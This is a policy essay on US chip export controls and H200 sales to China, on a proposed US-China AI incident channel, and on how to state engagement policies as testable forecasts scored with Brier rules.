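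It is unclear from the outside whether the H200 trade ended because China would not take the chips or because selling them had become an embarrassment in Washington. Nvidia had little reason to ship more chips while Beijing kept hundreds of thousands waiting. The company was also under pressure at home. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

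The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department issued new rules on another way for Chinese companies to get American computing power, which is to rent time in other countries on chips they cannot import. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) explains that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies.

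Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the changes, which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across linked data centers. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the 10,000 that several Chinese companies had each imported. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rules also require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorized users. There is an exception for customers based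 in the United States.

The announcement hints at a dispute within the administration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rules and directed their release. Three days later, Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) relayed a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other departments' objections.

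The new rules may have reduced the United States' leverage. Rented computing power resembles the consumable goods that Nincic found to be lasting inducements, because customers use it up as they pay for it and Washington can have it cut off. A chip in a Chinese data center, however, keeps working even if relations worsen. How much leverage remains depends on how many licenses the Commerce Department grants.

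### How the predictions turned out

Chinese companies still want American chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, they would be the best evidence yet that Chinese developers remain reliant on Nvidia. But large H20 orders failed to appear in 2025, so it is too early to count these as evidence.

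The prediction failed at the next step, because demand from companies did not turn into purchases. The analyst Gregory Allen had told Semafor that "Nvidia is going to sell a lot of chips to China", because Huawei's were so poor. He was probably right about Huawei's chips, but Beijing decided that Chinese companies should use them anyway. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

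The claim about research has little support, because a company as profitable as Nvidia is not short of money for research. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than twice that of a year earlier, and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-center processors to China. The $2.4 billion that China then paid equals about 2 percent of that forecast. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, had grown by 54 percent in a year to $8.2 billion, and it still made an operating profit of $64 billion. If Huang's $50 billion is a yearly figure, winning the whole Chinese market would have raised revenue by about 13 percent, enough for shareholders to notice.

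There is also no public sign that chip sales gave Washington influence. The American side kept chip controls out of the September AI talks, and neither government has announced a Chinese concession made to keep H200s coming. Trump's decision to allow the sales followed trade negotiations with Xi, so the United States may have received something for it. But that would be an ordinary exchange. The sales give Washington leverage only if China fears losing the supply, and a government that leaves 600,000 chips in warehouses does not seem very afraid of that. The two sides had come to depend on each other, as Germany and Russia did through the gas trade, and in this case the seller was left with a stockpile.

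### Replacing Chinese chips or adding to them

Whether American chip sales slow Huawei depends on what Chinese companies would have bought otherwise. Suppose China imports American chips with total computing power N, and a fraction d of that power replaces Chinese chips that companies would have bought. Chinese chipmakers then lose sales of N × d in computing power, and China's total computing power rises by N × (1 − d).

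If Beijing had admitted 200,000 H200s and d were 0.8, Chinese chipmakers would have lost sales equivalent to 160,000 of them, and China would have gained the computing power of the other 40,000. If d were 0.1, the chipmakers would have lost sales equivalent to only 20,000, and China would have gained the computing power of 180,000. Sacks's argument depends on a high d and Slotkin's on a low one, so they could disagree about the policy even if they agreed on everything else.

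In 2026, d was probably low. Prices were rising because companies could not get enough computing power, and in a shortage Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they produce. Beijing also steered the H200s toward training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved inference for domestic suppliers. This gave China the most useful part of the American offer and protected Huawei from competition in much of the rest of the market.

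Supporters reasonably reply that sales could hurt Huawei even if it never loses an order. A chipmaker improves its products partly by working with demanding customers. When a leading laboratory trains its models on Nvidia's chips, its engineers are not finding and fixing the faults in Huawei's software. This effect would take years to appear, and would show more in which chips Chinese laboratories use to train their best models than in Huawei's revenue.

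### What a short trial can show

The H200 policy lasted ten months, from the January rule to Nvidia's halt, and chips arrived in meaningful numbers for only about three of them. That was too little time to test whether Chinese developers would come to rely more on American software, because a company may need more than a year to choose a chip, build a data center around it and train a model there.

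The trial was also interrupted so often that Chinese buyers had good reason not to rely on American chips. Washington restricted their supply in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, and in late 2026 Nvidia itself stopped shipping. Copeland argues that states act on the trade they expect rather than the trade they have, and the same applies to companies. Even a Chinese executive who preferred Nvidia's chips, and whose government allowed them, would want a domestic alternative in case the next US administration cut off sales. A supporter of sales can therefore say that the United States never tried the policy properly, and that steady access from 2022 onward might have kept Nvidia's 95 percent share.

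Nobody can rule out that China would have stayed dependent on American chips if the United States had never restricted their sale. China had sought self-sufficiency since at least 2015, but its companies kept buying from Nvidia for years afterward, so the ambition alone did not keep American chips out. Once the controls were in place, Beijing had two chances to let sales build dependence, with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and it limited imports both times. The two decisions are not independent evidence, since the same leaders made both for much the same reasons. Still, the H200 was a far better chip than the H20, so quality was evidently not the main obstacle.

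This leaves the longer-term claim open, but testing it would require Washington to sell chips steadily for several years and China to agree to buy them.

### Did the restrictions work?

The case for restriction also rests on predictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the controls since 2022 are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and use frontier AI. If the controls work, then compared with free trade, China should have less computing power and its models should be further behind American ones. Its own chips should remain inferior, and smuggling should replace only part of what the controls stop.

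#### Computing power and domestic chips

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in their data, and China had 15 percent. The true gap could be quite different, because they estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their systems. American companies also spend much more on data centers, so some of the gap would exist without export controls.

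Prices are more direct evidence that the controls limit supply. The tripled price of H200 servers is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because Washington had licensed those chips and Beijing was holding them up. But servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would be unlikely to consider paying over three times as much for a Blackwell server if they could easily get the same capacity elsewhere.

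Chinese chips remain behind American ones. The H200 came out in 2023, and AsiaOne reported in November that Chinese alternatives still could not match some of its capabilities three years later. Allen attributes this to export controls, including the first Trump administration's decision to block TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Huawei has since had to rely largely on Chinese factories, which cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

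China's own chip output is growing, however. *BIS Reverses Course*, from Introl, a company that installs AI hardware, gives an estimate that the January rule would let China buy about 900,000 H200-class chips, twice what its own factories could produce in 2026. That implies a domestic capacity of around 450,000, though the two figures may not count chips in the same way. By August 2026, Chinese chips dominated the home market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Export controls hindered Huawei by keeping its chips worse than Nvidia's, but they also helped it because, together with Beijing's import limits, they removed its strongest competitor.

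#### Smuggling

Smugglers have brought a significant number of advanced chips into China. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, prosecutors unsealed a case involving $160 million of Nvidia chips, as Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* notes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is well above the figure of about 80,000 that Nvidia's licensed sales suggest for the autumn of 2026, but the estimate's wide range mostly reflects how little outsiders know about the smuggling.

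Smuggled chips are expensive and come without the maker's support, and a large laboratory may struggle to gather enough of them in one place. Renting chips abroad avoided those problems, so the November rules may affect Chinese developers more than another round of prosecutions would, though the rules are too recent to judge.

#### The gap between models

The evidence on models is the least favorable to restriction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap has fluctuated without clearly widening, even though the controls grew stricter over the same period. In autumn 2026, Bessent still described a valuable American lead, while Lim and Kok said China was only slightly behind.

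A steady gap can mean that the controls did nothing, or that China would have caught up without them. The second reading has some support from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese developers have also reduced their need for chips through more efficient training methods and, according to the American government, by distilling American models. Export controls on hardware do little to stop either.

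The quality of China's best model may be the wrong measure of what chip controls do. A company can train one excellent model with a limited supply of chips and then lack the capacity to serve hundreds of millions of users or run large numbers of AI agents. Controls could therefore limit how much China can do with its models without changing the gap in test scores. The rising price of servers is consistent with this, but nobody has published a good measure of the effect.

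#### Judging both policies by one standard

Supporters of controls can make their case impossible to refute, much as Clinton did with trade. If Chinese models lag, they can say the controls are working, and if the models catch up, they can say the controls have leaks and need tightening. Opponents can likewise treat Chinese progress as proof that controls backfire and Chinese weakness as proof that sales are harmless. Each side needs to say what evidence would show it was wrong.

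On the evidence so far, export controls have probably reduced China's supply of good chips, which was their immediate purpose, while chip sales did not produce the dependence they were meant to. But the controls have not visibly widened the gap between the best American and Chinese models. They have also given Chinese companies and officials a common interest in replacing Nvidia, which critics rightly count as a drawback.

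How much that drawback matters depends partly on timing. Restriction leaves China with fewer chips now, but its main drawback comes later, when a stronger Chinese chip industry no longer needs American suppliers. Someone who expects the most dangerous or decisive advances in AI within a few years therefore has reason to favor restriction, while someone who expects a rivalry lasting decades should worry more about what Huawei learns in the meantime.

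In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a middle course of selling only chips slightly better than the best ones China can make in commercial quantities, and holding China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. This would limit what China gains from each sale, but it would also give Beijing even less reason to buy. Beijing turned away most of the H200s on offer, so it is unlikely to accept dependence in return for a marginal improvement. The 10 percent ceiling would also become harder to enforce as Huawei makes more chips, because the United States can limit only the computing power it supplies.

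## How should an engagement policy be stated so that it can be proved wrong?

Supporters of chip sales and of chip controls can each fit almost any result to their view, because neither side said in advance what would change its mind. Supporters of trade with China did the same for two decades. *A new science of prediction* (Axios, 2020) reports that futurists like to say every policy is a prediction. Before a government opens talks with a rival, it can write down what it expects to follow, with a date and a probability.

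### The parts of a testable policy

| Element | What the government writes down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which ministry, company or leader should act differently | "China" seems to comply or not, depending on whom one asks |
| Conduct | The act that should start, stop or change | Any friendly gesture counts as success |
| Mechanism | Why the policy should cause the change | Nobody can tell which step failed |
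| Baseline | What the actor does now and would probably do anyway | The policy gets credit for an earlier trend |
| Early indicators | What outsiders or reviewers should see within months | Failure becomes clear only when reversal is expensive |
| Final indicator | The result the policy is for | Meetings and statements take its place |
| Dates | When each indicator should appear | Supporters can always ask for more time |
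| Probabilities | How likely each indicator is | "May" and "could" fit every result |
| Rival prediction | What supporters of another policy expect | Both sides explain the same result afterward |
| Stop rule | Which results end, narrow or extend the policy | Failure has no consequence |
| Authority | Who has to apply the rule | Everyone leaves it to someone else |

President Clinton's 1993 order on China's trade status specified the conduct required, the date and the official who had to judge it, but his own advisers thought the only penalty was unreasonable. Rowen's forecasts specified a measure and a date, but no official had to act when they failed. The 2015 hacking agreement shows why the baseline matters, because most of the fall in detected intrusions came before the two presidents met.

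### A theory has to rule something out

The demand that a claim be falsifiable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that starlight would bend by a specific amount as it passed the sun, and observations of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Adler explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper objected that a theory that fits every possible observation gives us no reason to expect one thing rather than another. Clinton's argument about Chinese internet censorship has the same form as the Adlerian explanations.

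A failed prediction seldom proves a theory false, because the prediction also depends on background assumptions. If the predicted result does not happen, either the theory or one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which. Rowen's supporters, for example, could keep his theory by saying that he had underestimated the time lag.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, thought a good repair to a theory predicts something new that observers then find, while a bad one only explains the failure away. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried both kinds. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's physics implied. Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet could be causing this, and observers found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Mercury strayed too, so he proposed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it.

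Lakatos's standard is useful for judging engagement because it lets supporters explain a failure as long as the explanation can itself be tested. If Robert Gates is right that China's crackdown shows engagement was working, the Party should have tightened control first and most where private business and foreign contacts were strongest. Evidence of that pattern would support his view. Without it, his explanation resembles the second planet Le Verrier proposed, which was meant to account for Mercury's orbit and was never found.

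Popper's rule also needs some adjustment when officials claim only that a policy will probably work. An official who gives a policy a 0.8 chance of working has allowed for failure, so one failure cannot refute the estimate. But the failure can count against the official's judgment, and it should count more the more confident the official was.

### Assumptions and signposts

Policymakers also need to know which failures to watch for. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organization RAND developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and ask which are vulnerable, meaning that they could fail within the period the plan covers. In a later book of the same title, James Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan depends heavily on it. For example, a plan for dinner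 for two on a restaurant's patio has the load-bearing assumption that the guest will be willing to come, which is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date.

The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways this assumption could have failed. An enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, public opinion could have forced a withdrawal, the United States could have disbanded its army, or the threat could have disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most likely of the five. Dewar and colleagues therefore warn against shortening the list too early.

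For each vulnerable assumption, planners then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that the assumption is weakening or strengthening. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. Planners at an Army workshop considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They could not find any single event that would clearly show this happening, because even several UN interventions in a row might mean little.

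The oil company Shell had more success with a gas platform it was considering in the North Sea. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners reasoned that Europe might drop the limit if Soviet politics loosened, and that a few identifiable people would probably lead such a change. Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan were on their list. In 1985 Gorbachev came to power and brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser.

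Planners who applied the method to chip sales would have written down, as a load-bearing assumption, that Beijing would allow the purchases. Beijing's resistance to the weaker H20 chip was a signpost that this assumption might fail, and the planners would have had to explain why the H200 would be different.

RAND's method also separates shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, repairing an unreliable car before the dinner is shaping, and asking a neighbor to lend one is hedging. For the incident channel, regular test calls would be shaping, and training American analysts to tell an accident from an attack without Chinese help would be hedging.

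The method has been popular with planners, but there is little proof that it improves results. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that watching a single plan over time cannot show whether the method worked without a competing plan for comparison. An engagement policy has the same problem, so its supporters need to know what supporters of the alternative predict.

### What forecasting tournaments found

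Officials might object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on what Beijing will do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades testing such forecasts. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, he collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts and found that most of them were only slightly better than chance, and that the experts who appeared most in the media did worst.

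Tetlock's later results were better. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams forecast hundreds of events in world politics. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, as he discusses in *Edge Master Class 2015*. His book *Superforecasting* reports that the team beat the official control group by about 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. According to *two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the best forecasters broke a hard question into smaller ones, looked up how often similar events had happened, adjusted for what was unusual about the case and kept updating their forecasts.

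The tournament scored forecasts with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, the score for one forecast is:

(p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

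Under the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, officials get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an official believes that an event has a 0.6 chance. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, if the official believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

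*Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides from Treasurers Roundtable, gives the top 2 percent of forecasters an average score of 0.25 in the first year. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so this is equivalent to about 0.125 on the scale where always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. The slides also put these forecasters 30 percent ahead of CIA analysts who could see classified information. That figure is less certain, because the two groups' forecasts were probably combined in different ways, and the method of combining forecasts greatly affects accuracy.

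These results mostly concern questions that resolved within a year. Tetlock's earlier work found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance on forecasts about five years ahead. He and his colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So there is much more reason to trust a forecast of whether Beijing will staff a hotline by next spring than an estimate of Chinese politics in 2045.

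#### Breaking up a long-range question

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock propose a way around this limit. Planners imagine several long-range futures, then write short-range questions whose answers would make one future look more likely than another. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies this to subjects that nobody can measure directly, such as "U.S.-China tensions", by having forecasters predict observable quantities that together approximate the subject.

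According to the Treasurers Roundtable slides, such questions should be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they mean. "Will I fall in love?" is too vague, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" is clear enough.

A cluster of precise questions can still mislead if it measures the wrong things, as Rowen's count of lawyers did. He needed questions that tested the weakest step in his argument, such as whether any county would hold a competitive election for its leader by 2000, or whether a court would rule against a senior Party official in a political case.

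### The incident channel, rewritten

The US-China incident channel rests on one sentence in each government's statement. In the White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries commit to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The sentence does not specify what either government will do differently. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since described the purpose as reducing risks and avoiding misunderstandings. "An incident channel will reduce risk" is a fair summary of the claim, but no observation could clearly count against it.

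A testable version might read: "If an AI system from one country causes a serious incident in the other, the first country's government will report it through the channel within 24 hours, before the other government asks. The second government will then be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack." As a baseline, EconoTimes reported in mid-November 2026 that the governments had not publicly said how the channel would work.

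"Serious" needs a definition that outsiders can apply. In this example, it means that an AI system gains unauthorized access to a network that runs electricity, water, hospitals, banks or armed forces in the other country. The 24-hour limit suits such intrusions, but it would be useless in the case that worries experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), where interference with a nuclear command network leaves a government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. The test calls in the third prediction therefore have a one-hour limit, though even that may be too long.

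The probabilities are illustrative. A supporter and a critic of the channel each give one for the same five events.

| | Prediction | Deadline | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both governments publicly name the office that answers the channel | March 31, 2027 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Both publish the same definition of a reportable incident | June 30, 2027 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Each government answers at least three of four unannounced test calls within an hour | September 30, 2027 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
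| 4 | In the first serious incident, the responsible side reports it within 24 hours, before the other asks | December 31, 2027 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Either government stops answering because of an unrelated dispute | December 31, 2027 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Past cases give some basis for these numbers. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Board of Trade the two leaders established after their May summit first met on November 13, about six months later. With the same delay, the incident channel would be operating by late March 2027. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in Miami in December 2026, which gives them an earlier chance to name the offices.

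The base rate for the fifth prediction comes from two suspensions by Beijing, of military channels in 2022 and nuclear talks in 2024. Two in a little over four years suggest a chance of roughly 0.4 in any one year, though this figure is too high because the count starts in a year with a suspension. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, so the first dispute could come early.

#### Scoring the predictions

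Suppose the first and third predictions come true and the other three do not. The governments name their offices and answer the test calls, but they never agree on a definition. Then a Chinese company's agents break into an American hospital network, and Washington hears nothing until it asks.

| | Result | Supporter's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offices named | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
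| 2. Common definition | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3. Test calls answered | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 4. Real incident reported | No | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 5. Cut off in a dispute | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The supporter forecast better overall, and the critic did about as well as someone who gives every question a probability of 0.5. But the channel failed when it mattered most, and the critic had given that failure a higher probability. The Brier score measures how accurately people forecast what would happen, not whether the policy worked. Someone who opened the channel expecting it to fail could score very well when it did. Five questions are also too few to establish who is the better forecaster, so the scores become useful only after several such policies.

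#### What each result would change

The government therefore needs a separate stop rule, which it should write before the results come in.

- **End** the channel if reviewers conclude that Beijing knowingly used it to send a false message, or if Beijing fails the test calls and fails again three months later.
- **Narrow** it if there is no common definition by the deadline, or if a serious incident goes unreported. Washington would keep the line open for a short list of incidents that both sides accept, and American defense plans would stop relying on it for anything else.
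- **Extend** it for two years if the test calls succeed and the first serious incident is reported on time. The next stage would add technical logs, which are harder to fake than a message.
- **Renew** it for one year if the test calls succeed but no serious incident occurs.

In the example, the result is a narrower channel. The rule for ending the channel is deliberately hard to satisfy, because keeping it has little downside.

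Bessent's department leads the talks, so it should not be the only judge of them. The leaders of both parties in Congress could appoint a small panel with security clearances to decide what had happened. The president's national security adviser would then have 30 days to apply the rule or publish a reason for waiving it and set a new date. If the adviser did neither, American participation would lapse.

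#### Testing the mechanism itself

The five predictions test whether governments use the channel, but not whether a message helps the government that receives it. American analysts could test this by recording the probability that an incident was an accident before they open the message and again after they read it. Suppose their estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.89, as in the earlier example of a warning with good technical evidence. If investigators later confirm an accident, the analysts' Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.01. If they find it was an attack, the score worsens to 0.79, and the message misled the analysts. Even a few such records would be better evidence of whether messages help than a count of the messages sent.

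### The same test for a policy of no contact

Under a policy of no contact, Washington would close the channel, end the AI dialogue and rely on its own defenses. Its supporters expect Beijing to lie or say nothing when it matters, so they think the United States loses little by not listening. That policy also depends on claims that could prove false.

| | Prediction under no contact | Deadline | Supporter of no contact |
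|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washington names one office that handles AI incidents from abroad | March 31, 2027 | 0.7 |
| 2 | That office publishes criteria for telling an accident from a state attack | June 30, 2027 | 0.5 |
| 3 | In at least three of four exercises, analysts find the right cause within an hour without Chinese information | September 30, 2027 | 0.4 |
| 4 | In the first serious incident, analysts establish within 24 hours whether Beijing ordered it, and later evidence agrees | December 31, 2027 | 0.6 |
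| 5 | Beijing keeps its military crisis lines open despite the closure | December 31, 2027 | 0.7 |

The matching stop rule would reopen contact if analysts mistook an accident for an attack or failed most of the exercises. It would extend the policy if analysts identified the first real case correctly and in time. It would narrow the ban to technical exchanges if Beijing responded by closing military communication lines. The two governments agreed in September to improve those lines, ABC News reported.

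Washington can test the first four predictions while the channel stays open, provided analysts reach their own judgment before reading any message from Beijing. If they were nearly always right on their own, the channel would add little even if Beijing used it honestly. If they were often wrong, supporters of no contact would have to explain how the United States would avoid retaliating against an accident. Only the fifth prediction requires cutting contact, which would be a lot to give up for a test.

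### Objections

#### The rival can game a published test

If Beijing knows that Washington counts answered test calls, it can answer every call and still hide real accidents. This is a serious problem for any indicator that is easier to produce than the conduct it represents, but less so when producing the indicator is itself useful. For example, a Chinese office that hires people to answer test calls also has people who can answer real ones.

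A government can keep some of its indicators secret. Officials would give a reviewer their predictions in a sealed file and publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that lets anyone check later that the file has not changed. They should still state publicly what conduct they want, since Beijing cannot meet a condition it does not know about. Officials could seal several contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, so the reviewer has to register every file and open them all on the same date. A leak would still let Beijing prepare for the hidden tests.

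#### Secrecy hides the indicators

The best evidence about an incident channel, including the messages themselves, may be classified. Reviewers from outside the agencies that run the policy could read it and publish only whether each prediction had come true. But they would still depend on those agencies for documents, and they may hesitate to offend the government that grants the security clearances they need for their jobs. Including at least one public indicator, such as the named offices, gives outsiders something to check themselves.

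#### Diplomacy needs ambiguity

Governments sometimes reach agreement only because each can read the text in its own way. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and that wording helped make the new relationship possible. If either government had demanded a definition of every term, they might not have reached an agreement.

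A government can sign an ambiguous text and still write down privately exactly what it expects to happen. In 1972 American officials could have recorded a prediction about Chinese conduct toward Taiwan over the next five years without changing a word of the communiqué. But internal documents leak. A report that the White House gave China only a 50 percent chance of keeping its word would embarrass both governments, and officials who expect such a leak will be tempted to write down a higher number.

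#### Rare disasters give little feedback

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a misread AI incident leads to retaliation, and a working channel would halve that chance. The chance of avoiding retaliation for ten years is 82 percent without a working channel and 90 percent with one. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the channel works should raise that to only about 53 percent after ten years without retaliation. A single case of retaliation would not prove the channel useless either.

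The worked example therefore depends on test calls, ordinary incidents and analysts' estimates, which can all occur many times before a disaster does. They are imperfect substitutes. A duty officer may answer a routine test but lack permission to speak in a real crisis, which seems to have been the problem with earlier Chinese hotlines. Holding some tests during political disputes would make them more realistic, but that is also when Beijing is most likely to see them as provocations.

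#### A stop rule may end a policy too early

A rule that ended trade after ten years without democracy would have cut off South Korea and Taiwan too early, since both took much longer to become democracies. Supporters of a policy that works slowly can reasonably ask for a late deadline, but they should then be able to name an intermediate step they expect sooner.

Even a well-timed rule will sometimes be wrong by chance. Suppose a Chinese office passes the test if it answers at least three of four test calls on time. A reliable office that answers 80 percent of calls on time would still fail 18 percent of the time. Ending the channel only after two failed rounds reduces the chance of wrongly ending it to about 3 percent. But for an unreliable office that answers only 40 percent of calls on time, the second round raises the chance of passing from 18 percent to 33 percent.

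Any threshold risks either ending a policy that works or continuing one that fails, so a government has to decide which mistake would do more damage. Ending a useful incident channel could be much worse than keeping a useless one for another few months, which is a good reason to allow a second round. Chip sales are different because the United States cannot recover the chips if the policy fails. A second chance would mean another shipment, so sales should stop after the first clear failure and resume only if new evidence justifies it.
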